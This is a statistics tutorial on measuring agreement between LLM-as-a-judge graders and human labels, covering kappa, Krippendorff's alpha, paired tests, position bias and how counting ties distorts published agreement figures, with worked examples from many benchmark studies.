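# Measuring agreement between automated graders and testing paired differences in AI evaluation

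## Several graders, one set of answers: the data and the questions

An automated grader is a program, usually a large language model, that reads the output of an AI system and scores it. Using one is also called "autograding" or "LLM-as-a-judge". *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, attributes the spread of autograding to the volume and growing complexity of AI evaluations, which human experts are too slow to grade.

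Automated graders make mistakes, so it is common to run several of them on the same answers. Evaluators can then use agreement coefficients to measure how much the graders agree beyond what chance would produce, and paired tests to check whether two systems, or two graders, differ by more than chance would explain.

### The item-by-grader table

Scores from several graders fit into a table with one row per item, one column per grader and a score in each cell. An item is one answer, transcript or agent run, and a grader is the language model, rule-based check or person that scores it. A grader that scores everything twice gets two columns. If two systems answer the same questions, each row represents one question, and the second system's answers get separate columns. The invented example below has six questions, two systems (X and Y), two automated graders (A and B) and a person whose verdicts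 serve as the trusted label.

| Question | A on X | A on X, repeated | B on X | Person on X | A on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| 3 | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| 4 | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| 5 | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 6 | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models each score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times. The resulting table is complete, with 35,172 model scores and a human score for every essay. Some verdicts are missing in *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models respect the norms of research integrity. Its two graders each received 21,600 responses. GPT-5.5 returned a usable verdict on 21,492 of them and Claude Opus 4.7 on 20,621, so any comparison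 of the two rests on the 20,548 responses that both graded. If the missing responses were also the contentious ones, agreement on the rest would overstate how often the graders agree overall.

### Four questions

To measure agreement between graders, or reliability, we compare their columns. In the example, A and B give the same verdict on five of the six answers from X. The two graders in *SciIntBench* agreed on 96.3% of responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.942 (a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement; its formula comes in the next section). Agreement that high means that swapping one grader for the other would change few verdicts, but both could still be wrong. Low agreement can come from random scatter or from one grader being consistently harsher, and the usual coefficients cannot separate these two causes. Dubois and colleagues simulated graders whose agreement coefficient fell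 below zero, and agreement rose substantially once they subtracted each grader's habitual leniency or harshness.

Repeatability is whether one grader gives the same verdict each time it sees the same input. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 pairs. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts were flips, meaning they went against the grader's own majority for that pair. The rate varied widely, with no flips in about three in ten pairs and 56% in one. The pairs were deliberately close in quality and the models are old, so 13.6% should not be used as an estimate for current graders on ordinary work. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers, so some flips may reflect order more than randomness. Other papers define consistency more broadly. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges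 Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, call a grader self-consistent if its verdict stays the same when the answer is translated or paraphrased, which is a harder test than repeating the same input.

Validity is the match between a grader's scores and trusted labels. A grader can be repeatable and still have almost no validity. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from 2024, score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers. But its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average scores from nine people (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation, 0 none), and were 23 points higher on average. The nine people agreed closely with one another, so noisy human labels probably don't explain the mismatch.

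Stronger graders have a less obvious form of the same problem. Sunkavalli's twelve models all correlated with the human essay scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient and the harshest were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Correlation does not measure this kind of offset, and averaging a grader's repeated scores makes the result steadier but no closer to the human score. The human scores came from online essay-correction platforms, and Sunkavalli treats them as a reference point, not as the truth.

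Trusted labels also come from grading. For *FinFIRST*, a benchmark of financial research questions, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had eight finance experts label 50 sampled evaluations and settle their differences, then checked the automated grader against the agreed labels.

Papers use the word "reliability" differently. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts "judgment validity", meaning accuracy against labels, as one component of reliability. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, separates reliability from validity because graders can be consistent while measuring the wrong thing. This narrower use of "reliability" is safer, because a reliability coefficient may not even describe the grader. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) computed a standard reliability coefficient from educational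 testing on the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5 and got 0.5223. The same coefficient on error-free verdicts was 0.5231. The set of answers largely determined the value, so it would be misleading to read 0.52 as a measure of the grader's quality.

Whether two systems differ is a separate question. In the example, grader A passes five of X's answers and three of Y's. A grader with poor validity can still compare the systems correctly if its errors affect both equally. X would still lead if A were two points too strict with everyone, but if A favours answers from its own model family, the lead may be due to that bias, however repeatable A's verdicts are.

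### Kinds of score

The choice of statistic depends on what the cells contain. A binary score has two values, such as pass and fail. A nominal score has several values in no order, such as the news categories "politics", "science" and "art". An ordinal score has an order but no fixed distance between steps, as when Vishnubhotla and colleagues had graders mark user requests as safe, dual-use or unsafe. A numeric score, like the essay marks, has distances one can add and average. All disagreements between nominal labels count equally, but on an ordinal scale "safe" against "unsafe" is a worse disagreement than "safe" against "dual-use". *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) therefore recommends Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha for nominal labels, weighted versions of them for ordinal ones, and measures including the intraclass correlation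 for numeric ones.

Evaluators can often choose which kind of score to use, because one rubric (a list of criteria with points attached) can yield several. One question in *FinFIRST* asks for Meta's advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all US social media advertising in 2025. Its rubric gives 20 points for identifying the right two sources, 50 for extracting the right figures, 10 for adding up Meta's four quarters, 10 for the division and 10 for reporting 72.45%. If an agent makes its only mistake in the division, it loses the 20 points for the division and the final answer, so its weighted total is 80 out of 100. It meets five of the seven criteria, or 71%, and fails under a strict pass mark, which requires all seven. The weighted total is more useful to an analyst who wants to know how far the agent got, but an analyst who plans to put the percentage in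 a client report will prefer the strict pass mark.

Weighting the criteria means judging what matters, and so does counting them all equally. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. With equal weights, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing outscores a plain answer that names Paris.

The choice of score can change which model ranks first. Wang and colleagues place Claude Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the weighted total, by 87.61% to 85.92%, but GPT-5.6 Sol leads on the strict pass mark, by 71.54% to 69.11%. The ranking also depends on how missing cells are treated. GPT-5.6 Sol returned no valid output on six of the 123 questions and Claude Opus 5 on one, and the benchmark counts these as failures. If each model is scored only on the questions it answered, the weighted totals are about 90.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.3% for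 Claude Opus 5, so GPT-5.6 Sol leads on both measures.

A pass/fail verdict can also come from applying a threshold to a numeric score, in which case a harsh grader wrongly fails some answers. With a threshold of 600 points, 56% of Sunkavalli's essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harsher graders.

### Agreement by chance

Observed agreement is the simplest measure of reliability for binary or nominal scores:

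observed agreement = items with the same verdict ÷ all items

It is hard to interpret alone, because graders who pay no attention to the answers will still agree on some of them. Take two graders who each pass 90% of items at random. Both pass an item with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They therefore agree on 82% of items without having read any. Had each passed half the items, the figure would have been 50%. In general:

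chance agreement = the sum, over all verdicts, of (first grader's rate of that verdict × second grader's rate of that verdict)

An observed agreement of 85% is therefore impressive if both graders pass half of the answers, but it means little if both pass 90%, because they would then agree 82% of the time by chance. Their agreement is only 3 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 18. Kappa and other chance-corrected coefficients use this comparison.

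Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each grader kept its overall rate of every verdict but its verdicts were unrelated to the items. It is a baseline and does not assume that graders actually work this way. Some statisticians object that the calculation takes these rates as given when they are part of what one wants to assess. This objection is strongest when one verdict is rare.

### Paired scores

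When two columns contain scores on the same items, each score in one is paired with a score in the other. Pairing matters because items differ in difficulty, usually by more than the systems differ in performance. Suppose system X scores 20, 50 and 90 on three tasks, and system Y scores 15, 44 and 86. X leads by 5, 6 and 4 points, a consistent difference that is easy to miss when each system's scores span about 70 points. Subtracting Y's score from X's on each task removes the effect of the task's difficulty and leaves the difference between the systems.

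*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents this way on 100 software engineering tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. The 3.6-point gap is an effect size, a measure of how large a difference is.

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the systems did not really differ. To estimate it, Vrdoljak and colleagues randomly flipped the signs of the task-by-task differences 20,000 times and counted how often the average gap was at least as large as the one observed. This happened about one time in five (p = 0.20).

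A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Here it runs from −1.4 to +9.7 points. The data are compatible with anything from a small lead for GPT-6 Astra to a large one for Claude Opus 5.5, so p = 0.20 does not show that the two are equal. With pairing, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, compared with about 7.2 for two separate sets of 100 tasks with the same spread of scores. Pairing would have reduced the margin further if the two models' task scores had been more strongly correlated, but the correlation is only 0.42.

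The three ideas also apply to agreement. James points out that a p-value for an agreement coefficient shows only whether agreement differs from chance, not how large it is or how precisely it is estimated. With enough items, even quite poor graders will pass that test.

### Where the tools came from

Nearly all of these statistics are older than the AI systems they are now applied to. Quinn McNemar, a psychologist at Stanford, published his test in 1947 for comparing percentages that come from the same people, as when one group answers two questions or the same question twice. The usual test for two percentages assumes separate groups, so it is wrong for such data. Medical researchers later used McNemar's test for matched patients.

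The kappa statistics came from psychology and psychiatry, where measurements were often clinicians' judgments. Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two judges who sort the same cases into unordered categories, such as diagnoses. In 1968 he added weights for disagreements, because confusing two similar disorders does less harm than confusing two very different ones. Joseph Fleiss, a biostatistician at Columbia University and the New York State Psychiatric Institute, extended the idea in 1971 to more than two raters per patient, and the raters could differ from patient to patient. In 1974 Robert Spitzer and Fleiss re-examined studies of 18 diagnostic categories and found satisfactory agreement for only three.

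Psychologists had several versions of the intraclass correlation for numeric ratings, and these can give very different values on the same data. In 1979, Patrick Shrout and Fleiss explained which version suits which study design. Klaus Krippendorff developed the statistic now called Krippendorff's alpha from about 1970 for content analysis, the systematic coding of newspapers, broadcasts and other texts. Coders in that field often leave some units unlabelled, and the labels may be of any type.

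People who use automated graders must, like these authors, base a decision on the verdicts of several fallible judges without an answer key. Automated graders have also made the data easier to collect. Fleiss's worked example in 1971 had 30 patients with six diagnoses each, while Sunkavalli, an independent researcher, collected 110,571 responses from graders for a single study.

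## Twenty-one language-model judges against human labels

Evaluators usually check an automated grader by comparing its verdicts with human labels on the same items. Many report the result as a percentage, with no correction for chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) computed both that percentage and Cohen's kappa for 21 language models. On one popular benchmark, kappa was about 39 points lower than the percentage. They attribute the difference to chance, but more than half of it probably comes from how they counted ties.

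### Cohen's kappa

With p_o for observed agreement and p_e for chance agreement, the formula is:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

The top is how far the two graders exceed chance, and the bottom is the furthest they could exceed it. Suppose a language model and a person each grade the same 100 answers:

| | Person: pass | Person: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: pass | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Model: fail | 5 | 20 | 25 |
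| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 60 + 20 = 80 of 100 answers, so the observed agreement is p_o = 0.80. By chance, both would pass an answer with probability 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.4875 and both would fail it with probability 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875, so the expected agreement is p_e = 0.575. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.575) ÷ (1 − 0.575) = 0.53, so they achieve about half of the agreement available beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance-level agreement, and a negative value is worse than chance.

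Kappa does not show which grader is more lenient. In the table, the model passes 15 answers that the person fails, and fails 5 that the person passes. If we swap the 15 and the 5, kappa is still 0.53, but the model is now stricter than the person. That difference matters a great deal in a safety test, so the table is worth publishing along with kappa.

### Verbal labels

In 1977 Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed labels for ranges of kappa: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. They gave no evidence for the cut-offs. Fleiss later suggested calling values above 0.75 "excellent" and values below 0.40 "poor", including those Landis and Koch had called "fair".

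No fixed scale for interpreting kappa can work well, because kappa depends on more than the quality of the graders. If two graders are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, their kappa is 0.49 with two equally common labels, 0.60 with three and 0.69 with ten. Their agreement goes from "moderate" to "substantial" with no change in accuracy. Kappa also tends to be low when one verdict is rare.

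*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for graders of AI agents' tool calls, still uses these labels to describe agreement between pairs of graders. Average kappa was 0.419 when graders had a reference answer and 0.559 when they did not. Both values count as "moderate", but the paper attributes the higher one to a prompt that narrowed the range of verdicts, not to real consensus.

Agreement between people on the same items is a better standard for judges. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the average kappa between two people was 0.801 over 1,994 items, and 27 of the 54 language models tested agreed with people about that well or slightly better. Agreement between people has to be measured on the same task, since people agree much less on some tasks than on others.

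### Results on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran their study in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. The 21 models came from nine providers and ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which now have successors. For each judgment, a model chose the better of two answers to a question. The researchers switched off or limited the models' reasoning where they could, so the results may not hold for graders that reason at length.

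The comparison uses three sets of human labels. MT-Bench records which of two chatbot answers people preferred, with ties allowed. JudgeBench has pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. "Exact match" in the table is the share of items on which the grader's verdict equals the human label.

| Benchmark | Items | Exact match | Kappa | Average gap |
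|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 0.79–0.85 | 0.38–0.51 | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 0.65–0.96 | 0.27–0.88 | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 0.83–0.96 | 0.62–0.90 | 10.2 points |

The order of the graders changed from one benchmark to the next. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7 went the other way, from 17th to 5th, and Claude Sonnet 4 was 13th on MT-Bench but 2nd on RewardBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all of them. (The paper's text gives Claude Opus 4.6 the same distinction, but its own table has that model 4th on RewardBench, by 0.001.)

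Some of this movement is noise. On MT-Bench, the graders from 5th to 17th place are only 3.5 points of kappa apart, and each value has a margin of error of roughly 3 points even if every comparison is independent, so Llama's 5th place there means little. Its 20th place on JudgeBench means more, because its kappa of 0.28 is too far below the leader's 0.88 to be explained by the benchmark's small size. The benchmarks also test different abilities. A grader can be good at predicting which chatbot answer people will like and still be unable to tell which of two proofs is correct.

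### Why the gap is so large on MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues explain the 38.6-point gap as follows. MT-Bench has three labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie), which they describe as balanced. Chance agreement is therefore about 1/3, and an exact match of 80% to 85% corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. But the formula does not give that result:

(0.85 − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 0.775

An exact match of 80% would give 0.70. An exact match of 85% would give 0.48 only if chance agreement were about 71%, which requires one label to be far more common than the others. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, as in the earlier example of graders who pass half or 90% of the answers at random, so the paper is also wrong to state that they raise it.

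Ties are a more likely cause. The paper and its appendix both define exact match as excluding every item that people called a tie. But the paper's kappa seems to include those items, since a chance rate of one third makes sense only if "tie" is one of the labels. If so, the two figures describe different sets of items, and subtracting one from the other does not isolate the effect of chance. The researchers plan to release the verdicts on individual items, which would settle the question.

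*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, reports that GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of 1,343 votes with ties included, and on 85% of the 859 votes in which neither side called a tie. With chance agreement of 1/3, 66% agreement is a kappa of 0.49. Comparing the 85% without ties to the kappa of 0.49 with ties gives a gap of 36 points, much like the one in the 2026 study.

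A calculation not in either paper shows that ties alone can produce the whole pattern. Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of answers, call 200 ties, and split the other 800 evenly between the first and second answer. Suppose also that a grader never calls a tie, picks the first answer half the time, and matches the human choice on 664 of those 800 pairs.

| | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
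|---|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | 664 ÷ 800 = 83% | 50% | 0.66 |
| Ties kept | 664 ÷ 1,000 = 66.4% | 40% | 0.44 |

The study's averages on MT-Bench are an exact match of 83% and a kappa of 0.44, which match the first figure in the top row and the last figure in the bottom row. Of the 39-point gap between them, 17 points come from correcting for chance on the 800 decided pairs, and the other 22 come from adding the ties back.

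The assumptions are realistic. In the 2023 data, about two thirds of the pairs of human votes contained no tie, as expected if each person called a tie a little under 20% of the time. Some language models rarely call ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions. A grader that almost never calls a tie will disagree with nearly every human tie.

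A more direct check comes from *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), which tested five of the same 21 models on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and kept ties as a label. Its kappas imply chance agreement of about 0.35. The table below uses this rate to predict kappa, first from the exact match in the 21-model study and then from the agreement Soumik measured with a basic prompt.

| Grader | Exact match, ties dropped | Kappa predicted from it | Agreement, ties kept | Kappa predicted from it | Kappa in the 21-model study |
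|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9% | 0.74 | 66.0% | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.74 | 65.0% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.76 | 65.0% | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.73 | 63.5% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 0.76 | 58.0% | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The agreement with ties kept predicts four of the five kappas to within 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4 is the exception, which may be due to the different prompt or to the small sample (its 58% has a margin of error of 5 points). The exact match is far off for all five.

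*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) compared eight graders with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two anonymous models. Voters called a tie about 40% of the time. Here too, excluding ties raised agreement, from 44–49% to 72–78%, and kappa, from 0.15–0.23 to 0.44–0.55. Kargi and Salinas also recomputed the three-label kappa, which includes ties, with chance agreement fixed at 1/3. It hardly changed, so the method of chance correction did not explain the low three-label figures.

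On JudgeBench and RewardBench, by contrast, one answer is always correct. With two balanced labels, chance agreement is 1/2, so the gap between agreement and kappa equals the share of disagreements. For example, a grader with 90% agreement has a kappa of 0.80. On RewardBench, the graders disagreed with the label on 8.8% of items on average, so the expected gap was 8.8 points, and the actual gap was 10.2. On JudgeBench, the expected gap was 20.9 points and the actual gap was 23.7. Chance correction explains most of the gap on both benchmarks, and the gap is smaller on RewardBench mainly because the graders made fewer errors there.

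The small remainder may again come from differences in which items are counted. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher exact match than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower kappa (0.84 against 0.88). This should not happen when both measures cover the same items and the two labels are balanced. It could happen if Gemini called a tie, or gave no readable verdict, on about 5% of items and exact match excluded those items.

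### Reading agreement when ties are possible

Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa alongside exact match, which is good advice as long as both are computed on the same items. Their rule of thumb that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench means a kappa of 0.48 should not be applied to other data. It also helps to report tie rates, because differences in how often graders call ties change both raw agreement and kappa. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, reports them for its eight graders.

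The average grader in the 2026 study had a kappa of 0.44 on MT-Bench, so it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. In the 2023 paper, two people agreed on 63% of votes with ties kept, which is a kappa of about 0.44 if chance agreement is 1/3. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports a similar result for people on MT-Bench, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected coefficient) of 0.478. Haldar and Hockenmaier attribute the gap between this and the same people's 82.7% accuracy to chance agreement. But their accuracy measures agreement with the majority vote, while alpha compares individual raters, so this gap also has more than one cause.

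Whether to keep ties depends on what the verdicts are for. In plain kappa, picking a winner where a person saw a tie counts as the same size of error as picking the loser. Someone choosing between two models will usually care more about the second error. Counting a missed tie as half a disagreement raises kappa in the 1,000-pair example from 0.44 to 0.53. For ranking many models, even a low kappa can be enough. The graders that Kargi and Salinas tested had kappas of 0.15 to 0.23 with ties kept, but their rankings of 55 models correlated with the human ranking at 0.87 to 0.98. Each model appeared in about 900 comparisons, so many errors cancelled out.

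### Repeatability and position bias

Norman and colleagues also measured the test-retest reliability of 17 of the graders by giving them the same pairs three to five times and calculating Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how well the runs agreed. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest alpha, 0.992.

The same model, Qwen, also had the worst position bias of all 21, meaning that its verdicts depended on which answer came first. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so a grader that ignores the order would pick the first-listed answer exactly half of the time. They define position bias as the distance between a grader's rate of picking the first-listed answer and one half, and Qwen's was 0.192. Reversing the order changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs.

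These numbers are not quite consistent. Only pairs on which the verdict flips can raise the share of first-place picks above one half, and by at most half the flip rate. A flip rate of 18.9% therefore allows a bias towards the first answer of at most about 0.095, which is half the published value. The published figure may be on a different scale from the one the paper defines, so the flip rate is safer to use.

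A test-retest study can make a biased grader look reliable because it repeats the conditions that mislead the grader. If the answers stay in the same order, a preference for the first one shows up in every run. A grader that always picked the first answer would have perfect test-retest reliability, but if the better answer came first half the time, it would be right only 50% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

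The usual software for running RewardBench would hide this flaw because it lists the better answer first in every pair. A grader that always picked the first answer would score 100%. Kappa would not reveal the flaw either, since the correct label never varies. A grader that picks the first answer 94% of the time has observed and chance agreement of 94% each, so its kappa is 0, as it would be for any other grader. Norman and colleagues avoided the problem by shuffling the order of the answers.

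MiniMax M2.7 showed the opposite pattern to Qwen. It had the lowest test-retest reliability on MT-Bench (0.888) but ranked 5th of 21 on JudgeBench with a kappa of 0.72, while Qwen ranked 19th with 0.29.

High repeatability depends partly on settings. The study ran every model at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable next word instead of sampling at random. Haldar and Hockenmaier left sampling on for three open models, and the models' test-retest reliability on MT-Bench was only 0.27 to 0.56. Turning sampling off made the graders repeatable but no more accurate. In spotting factual errors in summaries, their accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is within the ordinary variation between runs. Taking the majority verdict of three sampled runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

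Position bias has become smaller since 2023. In a test that year on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 24%. In the 2026 study, the average grader changed its verdict when the order was swapped on 10% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. Soumik calls position bias negligible, at 0.04 or less, but measured it by showing graders two identical answers. A grader can call a tie between identical answers and still be swayed by the order when two answers differ slightly, as the 2023 paper found.

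The standard remedy is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and to record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This helps only if a tie can be a correct answer. Soumik found that this method raised agreement with people on MT-Bench by 1 to 5 points, depending on the model. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is always clearly better, it lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11 points because every tie counts as an error.

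## A panel of graders giving yes-or-no verdicts

Cohen's kappa compares two graders, but many evaluations use a panel of three or more. Panels often do rubric grading, in which every grader marks each criterion as met or unmet. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examines which statistics suit these yes-or-no verdicts and shows that several popular ones are the same number under different names. The standard choices for a panel are Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.

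### Fleiss' kappa step by step

Suppose three graders judge ten answers on one criterion. Each answer is an item with three verdicts.

| Number of items | Yes verdicts | No verdicts | Pairs of graders that agree | Agreement on the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |

The first step is to find the share of grader pairs that agree on each item. For R graders, of whom r say yes, it is:

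agreement on an item = [r(r − 1) + (R − r)(R − r − 1)] ÷ [R(R − 1)]

A 2–1 split gives (2 + 0) ÷ 6 = 1/3. The observed agreement is the average over all items, (7 × 1 + 3 × 1/3) ÷ 10 = 0.80. This is the probability that two graders picked at random agree on a random item. It is higher than the share of unanimous items (0.70).

For chance agreement, we pool all 30 verdicts, of which 17 are yes and 13 are no. Two verdicts drawn at random from a pool with these proportions match with probability (17/30)² + (13/30)² = 0.509. The last step is the same ratio as in Cohen's kappa:

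kappa = (0.80 − 0.509) ÷ (1 − 0.509) = 0.593

*SLR-Eval* (2026) applies this formula to a much larger panel. In this benchmark, coding agents look for flaws in design proposals for software such as Linux and Kubernetes, and three models each judge every criterion three times. Across 39,698 response-criterion pairs, the average pairwise agreement was 94.1% and Fleiss' kappa was 0.836. All nine verdicts matched on 85.8% of the response-criterion pairs. Unanimity is a strict standard because a single dissenting verdict breaks it, even though 28 of the 36 pairs of verdicts still agree.

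### Pooled rates and interchangeable graders

Cohen's kappa computes chance agreement from each grader's own rate of saying yes, while Fleiss' kappa uses one pooled rate for all graders. Fleiss' kappa therefore generalises an older coefficient, Scott's pi, and not Cohen's kappa, as Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) point out in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*.

The choice matters when graders differ in leniency. Suppose grader A passes 80 of 100 answers, and grader B passes only 40, all of which A also passes. They agree on 60 answers.

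| Coefficient | Rates used | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's | 80% and 40% | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Fleiss' | 60% for both | 0.52 | 0.17 |

With two graders, pooling raises chance agreement by half the squared difference between their pass rates, here 0.4² ÷ 2 = 0.08. Cohen's kappa uses each grader's own pass rate to calculate chance agreement, so a difference in leniency lowers it less than it lowers Fleiss' kappa, which treats the difference as ordinary disagreement. When the pass rates are closer, the two kappas are nearly equal. In the previous section's table of 100 answers, where the model passed 75 and the person 65, Cohen's kappa is 0.53 and the pooled version is 0.52.

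Pooling makes sense if the graders are interchangeable. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes the assumption as a group of raters chosen at random from a larger population. That fits a hospital where different psychiatrists see different patients. A panel of language models usually consists of the same few named models on every item, and Fleiss' kappa does not depend on which of them dissents. The ten-item example is compatible with very different panels:

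| Who dissents on the three split items | Cohen's kappa, A and B | A and C | B and C | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each grader once | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.593 |
| Always grader C | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.593 |

In the second panel, C agrees less with the other graders than they do with each other, so it may need a new prompt or a replacement. The pooled figure doesn't show this, so kappa for each pair is worth publishing as well. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports it for its rubric verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.837 with GPT-5.4 but 0.746 with Claude Opus 4.6.

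Repeated runs of one model are even less interchangeable with runs of another. In *SWE Atlas*, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same responses five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 criteria. In *SLR-Eval*, 9 of the 36 pairings among the nine verdicts compare a model with itself, which raises the average agreement. If those pairings always agreed, the agreement between different models would be 92.1%, and kappa would be 0.78 instead of 0.84. The true kappa for different models probably lies between those two values. *SLR-Eval* also warns that repeated runs can share a model's errors. Different models can share errors too, as a later section explains.

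### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

In the ten-item example, the observed disagreement is 0.20. For the chance term, we draw two of the 30 verdicts without putting the first one back. They differ with probability 2 × 17 × 13 ÷ (30 × 29) = 0.508, so alpha is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.508 = 0.606. The calculation for Fleiss' kappa puts the first verdict back before drawing the second. When every grader judges every item and the categories have no order, this is the only difference. Rao and Callison-Burch give the exact relation for N items and R graders:

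alpha = kappa + (1 − kappa) ÷ (N × R)

Here that is 0.593 + 0.407 ÷ 30 = 0.606. The correction shrinks as the data grow, to about 0.001 with 100 items, three graders and a kappa of 0.6. *mimeo* (2026), a study of agent skills compiled from experts' public work, computed both coefficients for six sets of panel verdicts and found a difference of at most 0.002. Reporting both on complete yes-or-no data therefore adds nothing. Alpha is more useful when some verdicts are missing or the categories have an order. Like Cohen's kappa, both can be very low when one verdict is rare, a problem that Gwet's coefficients address (see the next section).

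Neither coefficient measures whether the panel is right. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tried to raise alpha by having Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the rubric clauses on which five graders disagreed most. On SummEval, a set of news summaries scored from 1 to 5, alpha rose by 0.069, but agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. Alpha hardly moved when the same model edited an equal number of other clauses, so clarifying the contested clauses did make the graders agree more with each other. On the yes-or-no criteria of HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, alpha started at only 0.375, and the rewriting did not raise it.

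### Five names for one correlation

Some evaluators code yes as 1 and no as 0 and report a correlation. For two graders, let a be the number of items on which both say yes, b and c the numbers on which only the first or only the second does, and d the number on which neither does. The phi coefficient is:

phi = (ad − bc) ÷ √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Rao and Callison-Burch show that four other coefficients reduce to phi on yes-or-no data:

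- Pearson's correlation, computed on zeros and ones, simplifies to this formula.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient, common in machine learning, is the same formula under another name.
- Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks. Two possible values produce only two ranks, so ranking just rescales the data, and rescaling does not affect Pearson's correlation.
- Kendall's tau-b compares pairs of items. The graders order a pair the same way if both say yes to one item and no to the other, which happens for a × d pairs. They order it in opposite ways for b × c pairs. The correction for ties then produces the same denominator as in phi.

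For the 100 answers in the previous section, all five are 0.545. Reporting three of them side by side would make one piece of evidence look like three. On graded scores, such as marks from 1 to 10, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients can differ, and each may be informative. If one grader gives every item the same verdict, phi is undefined because its denominator is zero.

Cohen's kappa has the same numerator as phi, apart from a factor of 2, but a different denominator. Kappa is never further from zero than phi, and when phi is not zero, the two are equal only if both graders say yes equally often. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore interpret the gap between them as a measure of how much a grader's rate of saying yes differs from the human rate.

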